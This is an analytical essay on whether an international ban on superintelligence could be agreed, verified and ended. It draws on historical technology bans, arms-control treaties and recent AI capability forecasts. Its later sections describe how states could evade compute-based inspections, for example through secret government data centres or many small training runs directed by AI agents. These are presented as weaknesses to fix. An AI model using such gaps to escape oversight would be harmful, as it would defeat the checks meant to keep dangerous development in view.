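The Outer Space Treaty lets countries visit each other's bases on the Moon, but gives them no right to inspect satellites orbiting the Earth. The American government thought its tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*. But Porteous reports that the government could not tell whether a satellite carried a nuclear weapon. Inspectors would have a similar difficulty telling whether a data centre was being used for illegal AI.

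Scharre and Lamberth count the treaty as a success, but it allows dangerous preparations. According to The Space Review, the Johnson administration had to decide what would count as a violation after two incidents in 1967, and it set a precedent that testing such a weapon would not. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. President Putin denied it, and the treaty provides no way to settle the dispute.

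The Seabed Treaty of 1971 bans nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction from the ocean floor more than 12 miles from the coast. The Soviet Union wanted to ban all military equipment there and open every installation to inspection. The United States refused because it used sensors on the seabed to listen for submarines. It argued that a nuclear installation would be too large to hide easily, so countries could rely on their own observations.

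Submarines could already carry nuclear missiles and were harder to find than a fixed site, so governments gave up little. The ban has held.

### Environmental warfare and blinding lasers

In the early 1970s the American government worried that armies might learn to use the environment as a weapon. The United States had already seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to make rain fall on enemy supply routes, but more powerful methods did not exist. It renounced environmental warfare in 1972 and then sought a treaty.

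The resulting convention, which opened for signature in 1977, forbids hostile changes to the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". It has no inspectors, but members can complain to the UN Security Council. Countries can still study the weather and try to change it for peaceful purposes. No army has fielded weapons of this kind, although Scharre and Lamberth think some would have military value.

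Blinding lasers were much closer to use when governments banned them in 1995. The ban covers lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, but allows "dazzlers", which blind them only for a short time, so an army could still legally disable enemy soldiers. Many countries could build blinding lasers, and no inspectors look for them, yet no army has fielded them.

Scher and colleagues cite the laser ban as a precedent for preventing a dangerous technology. The annotated treaty from If Anyone Builds It acknowledges that the ban differs in a major way, since it doesn't try to stop people from testing a laser weapon or making one by accident. A laser also stays under its owner's control, so governments can wait to respond until someone uses it.

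### Mining, cloning and gene editing

Bans on civilian activities may be a better guide to AI, because companies and scientists build most of it.

In 1991, governments signed a protocol in Madrid that forbids mining in Antarctica except for scientific research. They had negotiated a treaty in 1988 that would have allowed supervised mining, but Australia and France refused to accept it. Members can inspect each other's Antarctic stations, and a mine would be hard to hide. Nobody has opened a mine there, but the value of the minerals was uncertain and extracting them would have been extremely expensive.

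From 2048, any country with a vote under the Antarctic Treaty can ask for a review. Even then, the mining ban stays in place until binding rules exist for deciding whether, and under what conditions, mining is acceptable. The mining ban is one of the closest precedents for a ban that ends only when certain conditions are met, as the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence proposes.

Human cloning became a political issue in February 1997, when Scottish scientists announced that they had produced a cloned sheep, Dolly. Less than a year later, the Council of Europe opened for signature a treaty banning the creation of a human being genetically identical to another. At the United Nations, governments disagreed about whether to also ban cloning embryos for medical research. They never agreed on a treaty, and in 2005 they adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

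Nobody has shown that a cloned baby has been born, although a company called Clonaid claimed in 2002 that one had. Cloning a person would have been dangerous for the child and offered most parents little that other fertility treatments did not. Research on cloned embryos looked more useful, and governments could not agree on whether to ban it. Governments negotiating a superintelligence ban might likewise agree to ban the most extreme systems but disagree about useful AI just below that level.

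Gene editing is the clearest recent failure. A 1997 European convention forbids changing the genes that people pass on to their descendants, but many large countries never joined. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit said that creating babies with such changes would be irresponsible until the safety problems were solved and there was "broad societal consensus". The Statement on Superintelligence sets very similar conditions.

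Three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to protect them from HIV. Chinese guidelines already prohibited this. A court sentenced He to three years in prison, and China later strengthened its criminal law. His small team had broken a widely shared rule, and outsiders learned of it only afterwards.

### Mirror life

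In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. The molecules of living things have a particular handedness, like a left or right glove, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite versions. The scientists feared that immune systems might not recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. They thought building one was at least ten years away.

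Some of the scientists who called for a halt to mirror life had worked towards it themselves. The group asked other scientists not to create mirror bacteria and funders not to support the work, but wanted research to continue on individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines. At conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed which research should be off limits. The call had no legal force, and it is too early to know whether scientists will keep following it.

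Like superintelligence, mirror life could harm the people who made it. The case also shows that researchers can turn against their own project before an accident. But they gave up relatively little by abandoning mirror bacteria, since most of the expected medical benefits came from mirror molecules rather than the bacteria.

### Comparing the bans

The table includes the scientists' call on mirror life, although it is not a law. The entries for expected value are rough judgments.

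| Ban | Technology at the time | Expected value | How others could check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projectiles from balloons, 1899 | Balloons but no aeroplanes | Unknown, then high | Attacks were visible | Expired in 1905 |
| Gas projectiles, 1899 | Not yet used in war | Unknown | Attacks were visible | Failed in the First World War |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | Possible but not deployed | Low | Tracking satellites, without seeing inside | Held, but the United States accuses Russia of developing one |
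| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | Possible but not deployed | Low | Countries' own observation | Held |
| Environmental warfare, 1977 | Cloud seeding | Some | Complaints to the Security Council | Held |
| Antarctic mining, 1991 | No mines | Uncertain and distant | Inspection of stations | Held |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Possible but not in general use | Some, with a legal substitute | No inspections | Held |
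| Heritable gene editing, 1997 | No precise method | High for some families | National regulators | Broken in 2018 |
| Human cloning, 1998 | A cloned sheep | Low | National regulators | No confirmed births |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | At least ten years away | Low | Scientists and funders | Too early to judge |

Some bans succeeded even though the technology, such as blinding lasers or environmental weapons, could have been useful to armies. These bans were narrow and left armies other ways to fight. Bans failed when someone expected a large gain from the technology, such as a military breakthrough or the fame of a scientific first.

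Few of these bans included inspections, so inspections do not explain their success either. Countries could accept weak checks partly because a violation would have done limited damage. Supporters of a superintelligence ban cannot accept the risk of a violation, so the draft by Scher and colleagues borrows inspection methods from treaties on existing weapons.

### Treaties on existing weapons

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements since the Second World War that require verification. It finds only two major ones in other areas of arms control, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a treaty on conventional forces in Europe that has since collapsed. Governments therefore have a good deal of experience with intrusive inspections, but mostly for nuclear weapons.

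When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, many people expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades. Nine have them today. People disagree about how much credit the treaty deserves. Sceptics think countries joined because they did not want the weapons anyway, so the treaty did not change their behaviour. The Washington research institute CSIS describes this argument in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*. Its companion article, *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, reports that statistical studies have reached different results.

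By 2022, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed 99% of their declared chemical weapons under international supervision. But Syria used chemical weapons after joining. Scharre and Lamberth argue that fear of retaliation restrained armies more than the law did. In the Second World War, the major powers had large stocks of gas but rarely used it in battle, because they knew it would not win the war and the enemy could use gas in return.

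The 1991 START treaty and its successors cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals. The rules were complicated, but only two countries had to agree on them. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, 2026). Two other treaties between the same countries broke down partly because of other countries' weapons. The United States left a treaty on missile defence because it feared North Korean and Iranian missiles, and Russia complained that a ban on medium-range missiles did not apply to China. An AI agreement between the United States and China could come under similar pressure if a third country caught up.

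The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is the most worrying precedent. The Soviet Union joined the ban while building a huge secret weapons programme, which continued into the 1990s. The convention had no inspectors, and Shaw and colleagues write that it still has no effective way to verify compliance. Biological research is also hard to police because a laboratory can use much of the same equipment for vaccines and weapons. AI data centres similarly have many legal uses. Most other members kept to the convention despite the Soviet breach, but a secret superintelligence project of that size could defeat the purpose of a ban.

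### Which treaties achieve their aims?

Steven Hoffman and colleagues spent ten years on a broader study, published in 2022 in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), that gives reason for caution about treaties in general. They searched 11 databases and 24,096 records, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties statistically.

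Only about 82 of those studies, covering 53 treaties, gave enough detail to combine, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier. The researchers converted the results to Z-statistics, which measure how far a result is from zero compared with its uncertainty. This let them combine evidence on subjects as different as trade and child labour.

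*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, but those on the environment, human rights, humanitarian problems, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. Some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour, perhaps because repressive governments signed it to look good and faced few consequences for ignoring it.

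Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expelling a country from a treaty's governing bodies, was the only design feature that seemed to help. Systems for complaints, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also tended to do better, though the evidence was weaker.

These findings support starting with a small group of countries, but they give less support for relying on inspections. The 2025 draft is weakest on the feature most associated with success, because either founding member could block a finding against itself. However, many oversight systems only require governments to submit reports, which is very different from putting foreign inspectors inside data centres.

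The study has important limits for this question. It included only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out START. A treaty may also show no measurable effects because nobody has studied it well enough. Bans on technologies that do not exist are especially hard to study this way, because statisticians have little to compare if, for example, no country has put nuclear weapons on the seabed.

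Trade treaties worked with or without enforcement, possibly because members profit from following them. Unless the leading countries thought superintelligence was too dangerous to build, a ban would require them to give up something they expect to profit from.

### What superintelligence has in common with the successes

Superintelligence has some of the features that helped earlier bans. No army or company depends on it yet, so governments would not have to take away a system already in use. Only a few countries could build it soon, and they rely on a small number of chip suppliers. People could keep many useful kinds of AI, much as armies could keep dazzlers under the ban on blinding lasers.

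AI differs most from the banned technologies in its expected value. Dodge and Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that AI could greatly increase a country's power, and that this is why the United States, China and others are investing so heavily. Companies also expect large profits from replacing human work. None of the successful bans in the table required the great powers to give up anything of comparable value.

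It is also harder to define what a ban on AI would prohibit. Scharre and Lamberth observe that "no AI" is much less clear than "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI and use it for so many things. A ban on superintelligence is narrower, but the clearest limit it could set, a cap on compute, would also restrict many systems that are not superintelligent.

Fear of retaliation may not deter countries from building superintelligence either. An army that used gas had to expect gas in return, but a country that built a superintelligence it could control might leave its rivals unable to respond. Those rivals would therefore have a strong reason to build their own first or attack the project before it was finished.

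The failed Baruch Plan for atomic energy suggests another obstacle. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that rivals are unlikely to see a proposal as fair if it preserves one country's technological lead. China could object on those grounds to a freeze that let American companies keep using better models.

Much therefore depends on whether leaders think a superintelligence could be controlled. If they think it could not, they would see it as like a mirror bacterium, which would threaten its makers along with everyone else, and the precedents for restraint are fairly encouraging. Leaders who think it could be controlled would see it as more like a nuclear weapon. Governments have limited the number of nuclear weapons and slowed their spread, but the great powers have never agreed to give them up.

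## Could a ban be put in place and enforced?

Leaders who believed that nobody could control a superintelligence would still have to agree on a ban, catch anyone who broke it and decide when to end it. Critics think a ban would fail at one of these steps, or succeed only by giving governments frightening powers. The 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues deals well with the worry about large secret data centres, but is much weaker on how a ban would end and on existing AI that can do research.

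### Would governments agree?

Amodei calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable, and even people who want one often doubt it can happen. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser and more coordinated civilisation would probably hold back a good deal in building advanced AI, but it is fairly pessimistic about national regulation and more so about international restraint. History gives this pessimism some support, since there is no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

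An online commenter on the draft argued that if China proposed the agreement, American politicians could accuse it of trying to slow the United States down. The commenter added that a president who took the danger seriously would still need the support of politicians and business leaders, many of whom would see the agreement only as a loss of power.

Scher and colleagues concede that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop. They expect leaders to act once they understand that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. Political will can change quickly. In 2026 the heads of several AI companies went from racing each other to calling for a slowdown, partly because of a single hacking incident. But understanding the risk may not be enough, since a leader could believe there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and still think losing to a rival would be worse.

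A ban might also come too late, because an event frightening enough to make governments agree to a treaty might involve AI that the treaty could no longer contain.

Some strategists would therefore rely on the fear of sabotage instead of an agreement. If one state tried to dominate the others with AI, its rivals could secretly disrupt its training runs or damage its data centres, so no state would dare to try. The strategists call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep a conflict limited, governments would build data centres far from cities and say in advance how they would escalate.

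This approach doesn't need a treaty, but each government would have to recognise when a rival's ordinary AI research had become a bid for dominance. Without inspectors, it would often have to guess. Scher and colleagues keep the threat of force and add inspections, which make a mistaken attack less likely. They chose not to require data centres to be far from cities, because they think other governments could probably shut one down without much harm to people nearby.

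### Could a state hide a project?

In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that makes controls on nuclear weapons at least somewhat enforceable. The main techniques of AI are well known, and a rival state can match the best models within months. They expect that any attempt to stop the technology from spreading would constantly erode.

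Supporters of a ban reply that advanced chips are scarce in a similar way. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Two or three companies make most of the fast memory the chips need. China has its own growing supply chain, but nobody could easily build another one in secret.

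The argument that rivals catch up within months is also weaker against a ban than it looks. Followers catch up quickly partly because they can copy a leader's methods and learn from its models. If the leader stopped, they would have to make the next discoveries themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan were mainly writing about keeping existing abilities away from criminals and hostile states, where their argument is much stronger.

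The dependence on Taiwan creates a diplomatic problem because China claims the island and would object to Taiwan signing a treaty as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an arrangement used for nuclear power. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with the United States.

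Large data centres would be much easier for inspectors to find than small ones. Scher and colleagues consider a site with 100,000 AI chips easy to find and one with 10,000 probably easy too. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. Inspectors could check for disguised large sites by visiting the few kinds of factory that use as much electricity, such as aluminium smelters.

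Sites that governments already keep secret would be the hardest to check. The draft would allow lighter checks at sensitive data centres, such as those of armies and intelligence agencies, relying more on automatic monitoring and giving foreign inspectors less access. Few great powers would sign without this concession, but a government planning to cheat would probably do so at one of these sites.

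A government could also break the agreement openly. Suppose a country had a million H100s in declared sites, expelled the inspectors and started training. At half their peak speed, the chips would repeat Grok 4's training run in under 12 days. If the world had instead destroyed its AI chips and dismantled the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think a country might take a decade or more to rebuild what it needed. They decided against this because people would lose the AI services those chips run, so their plan relies on other members being ready to act within days or weeks.

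A ban could probably expose a large secret project outside government sites, as long as training a leading model takes thousands of chips. It would offer much less protection against a powerful state that no longer cares about getting caught.

### Can governments police research?

Kapoor and Narayanan expect enforcement to require increasingly broad controls. To keep dangerous AI from spreading, governments would have to restrict open models and perhaps online access to the best models. Before long, they might also control which research people could publish. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of such controls where they would stop, for example whether they would limit the movement of AI researchers between countries.

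Their historical example is encryption, which scrambles messages so outsiders cannot read them. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later removed most restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

Scher and colleagues cite the same controls as a precedent for restricting AI research, because the controls held back the private use of encryption until 1996. Both accounts can be true, since the controls delayed the technology for some years and much of what they delayed was useful.

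The main reply to this objection is that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI. Most of them want a legal job and the respect of their colleagues, so Scher and colleagues think that ending funding and publication would have a large effect even without much policing. They also point to the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful work. A similar programme could employ researchers who lost their jobs to a ban, though it would have to compete with what a secret project might offer.

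Scientists have sometimes limited their own research. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining the DNA of different organisms, including a ban on some especially dangerous experiments. The biologists could describe those experiments precisely, but AI researchers find it harder to define the dangerous experiments in their own field.

One commenter summarised this part of the draft as a committee that decides what counts as AGI research and bans it. The commenter suggested some sharper tests:

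- **Declared task:** Researchers must name a specific problem, such as how proteins interact, and it cannot be as broad as predicting text.
- **Copying:** A system is illegal if other researchers can move it to a different field and it still works well.
- **Dangerous uses:** A system is illegal if a team of testers can use it to do certain forbidden things.

The copying test would probably ban the protein model ESM3, because the transformer design behind it also works on text. The declared task test would allow ESM3, but it would also let someone develop a general method while working on proteins. One of the draft's authors replied that the team did not yet have good answers about the details. The commenter also worried that a committee under pressure could draw a poor boundary and pretend it was a good one.

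A research ban would work best against open publication, which spreads each improvement around the world, and worst against government laboratories. Whether the ban is worth its drawbacks depends on how fast methods improve, because lowering the compute limits might be enough for several years, but only if progress is slow.

### How much power would enforcement create?

*Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, by an adviser to the US government on chip export controls, argues that controlling AI chips would intrude on people's freedom more than controlling uranium does. A government can make sure that uranium goes only to power stations without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and a government would have to monitor the people who use them directly.

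The adviser spent months looking for a technical way to identify only the dangerous uses while protecting everyone else's privacy, and concluded that there was probably none. Whoever controlled the world's computing power might use it to make an authoritarian government permanent, especially while many democracies are weakening. The adviser thinks this could be worse than extinction, and that strict controls are probably more dangerous than the risk they are meant to prevent.

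Scher and colleagues agree that governments could abuse parts of their plan, but think superintelligence would concentrate power far more. If a company built a superintelligence it could control, perhaps one to ten people might end up in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. Scher and colleagues would limit the risk of government abuse through shared international control, narrow legal powers and openness about how officials used them.

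This reply is convincing to someone who expects superintelligence within a few years unless governments ban it. Someone who thinks it is decades away, or impossible, would be accepting new state powers now to prevent a threat they consider distant or nonexistent. The reply also compares a ban only with an uncontrolled race. A licensing system might prevent some of the same abuses by companies and require less international monitoring, though it would do less to stop a superintelligence.

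The draft's own safeguards are fairly limited. The United States and China would have to agree on most decisions, so neither could easily use the system alone. But a company or citizen harmed by a decision would have no international court to appeal to, and negotiators would need to add one.

The adviser's technical objection depends on what inspectors have to find out. If they only need to distinguish training a model from running one, they can limit the connections between chips without reading anyone's conversations. Once chips can securely report on their own use, inspectors could also stop working on site. Scher and colleagues expect this technology to take two to five more years to develop, and perhaps another year or two to add to existing chips.

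But if inspectors also have to find out what a running model is doing, someone has to examine its work. AI companies already scan some requests for signs that a user is trying to make biological weapons. Extending this scanning to all AI research and having foreign officials check the results would be far more intrusive, and the adviser's objection would fully apply.

Kapoor and Narayanan would rather make society better able to withstand attacks. They would pay experts to find weaknesses in the computers of hospitals, schools and power grids. They would also improve screening of synthetic DNA orders and track access to dangerous materials to make biological attacks harder. These measures work whether or not an attacker used AI, and they put no limits on what AI companies can build.

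Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks are much cheaper to carry out than to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI might learn to attack power grids before anyone had secured them. Both sides have a point, and governments could follow both plans. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that if controls on AI were the main defence, one discovery that made training much cheaper could leave society exposed. This is a good reason to strengthen defences even under a ban, but a weaker argument against having one, because they are discussing people who misuse AI, and better computer security might not stop a superintelligence that could invent new attacks.

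### How would a ban end?

The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would keep its ban at least until there is broad scientific consensus, but it does not specify who would measure that consensus. Scher and colleagues list several possible conditions, including an established consensus that alignment methods work, strong controls against misuse, and a cautious international project to build the AI. Leaders might also want solutions to mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Superintelligence would be safer under these conditions, but none of them comes with a test for whether it has been met.

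In an online debate about the draft, critics gave this as a reason to prefer a supervised build-up. Governments would first take control of the chips, then let developers make more capable models as long as they could show that people controlled them. Those models would help with safety research. One critic said a major drawback of the draft was that it would slow this research along with everything else.

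A defender of the draft answered that its council could approve new projects once there was credible evidence that they were safe, and that people would know much more by then than anyone writing conditions today. Researchers who needed more computing power for a safety experiment could ask the council for it. The critic replied that the two plans would then be nearly the same. They still disagree about whether development should continue by default while people gather evidence, as it would under the build-up, or stop, as it would under the draft.

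Negotiators could narrow this gap by setting a test for each small step instead of one for superintelligence. For example, they might triple the cap on training compute only after models at the old cap had passed agreed tests for two years. Starting from 10²⁴ FLOP, six increases over 12 years would bring the cap to about 7 × 10²⁶, slightly more than Grok 4 used. At each step, officials would have to judge a model only somewhat larger than those they had already studied. The tests would still be imperfect, and better training methods would make models improve more at each step than the added compute suggests, so officials might need smaller increases.

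Politicians would decide whether to relax the draft agreement's limits, whatever the scientists concluded. The United States and China would both have to agree, so either could keep the ban in place for as long as the agreement survived. A government that expected to fall behind once development resumed would have a reason to judge the evidence unconvincing.

The agreement might also collapse before anyone met the conditions. The critic who objected to slower safety research worried most about this, because such arrangements had often broken down in war games. With a 3% chance of collapse each year, the agreement would have a 74% chance of lasting ten years and a 40% chance of lasting 30. Scher and colleagues think leaders may one day have to choose between trusting a ban that someone may be secretly breaking and abandoning it to build superintelligence themselves.

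They would prefer a halt that could last for decades, but say that five years might also reduce the risk substantially. Governments could therefore begin a ban without knowing exactly how it would end. But an undefined end would make the ban more fragile, because a government is more likely to tolerate a limit if it knows what would loosen it.

### Is it already too late?

Scher and colleagues thought their agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, while existing AI could do little AI research. They wrote that once AI could substantially automate that research, governments would also have to control how people ran existing models, and that checking compliance might become impossible.

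METR's latest results suggest that this point is much closer. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, mostly in software, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

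If that continued for another year, the horizon would reach about 270 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time work. After two years it would be about 2,700 hours, more than a year of work. Governments could easily spend two years negotiating, so they would need to design the agreement for the AI that would exist when the talks ended.

These figures come from tasks whose answers a computer can check, but research also takes judgement. A model that can do a week of programming may still need a person to decide which program is worth writing. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor was not surprised that they fell short on open-ended tasks.

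Some forecasters expect this to change soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think superhuman AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They count AI researchers as superhuman once a company would rather rely on them alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The most aggressive of their previous forecasts, Daniel Kokotajlo's, gave a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. The new forecast relies heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled, so it should not count as separate evidence.

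A compute limit could still slow AI researchers, because they need chips to test their ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that the speed of research has roughly doubled without a shortage of chips for experiments, which rules out the strongest claims about such a shortage. But a shortage could still appear later, and some discoveries may depend on training at a larger scale than before. If so, a ban on large training runs would also slow the search for better methods.

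However, the draft does not require developers to report training runs below 10²² FLOP, which leaves a good deal of room for small experiments. A data centre with 10,000 H100s working at half speed could complete a run of that size every 34 minutes, or about 300 a week. A person might struggle to plan and interpret that many, but a group of AI agents might manage it. A separate article could still make the research illegal, but inspectors who checked only the size of the runs would not detect a violation.

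Slow cables between servers would not solve this problem either, because each experiment could fit on a single server. The agents planning the experiments would use the chips much as a chatbot does when answering customers.

The draft's main assumptions have held up unevenly:

| Assumption in 2025 | State of the evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Training a leading model takes thousands of special chips | Probably still true, though better methods keep reducing the number |
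| A few companies control the supply of those chips | Largely true, though China is building its own supply |
| Running existing models adds little to AI research | Doubtful, given METR's findings about Anthropic |
| Tracking a few thousand researchers would reveal most forbidden work | Weaker, because one person can now direct many AI agents |
| No government has a large secret AI data centre | Unknown, but governments have more reason to build one |

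It is therefore too late to rely on the 2025 text as written, but probably not too late for a stricter agreement. Negotiators could limit the total compute each site uses for small training runs, which would close the gap in reporting without anyone reading users' conversations. They could also require the most capable models to be kept in monitored data centres, with a record of the research those models do. This would be intrusive but would affect far fewer people than monitoring every chatbot.

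The second measure would work only for models that their developers have not released for download. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If governments waited much longer than that, people around the world could already have copies of models as capable as those the agreement was meant to contain.
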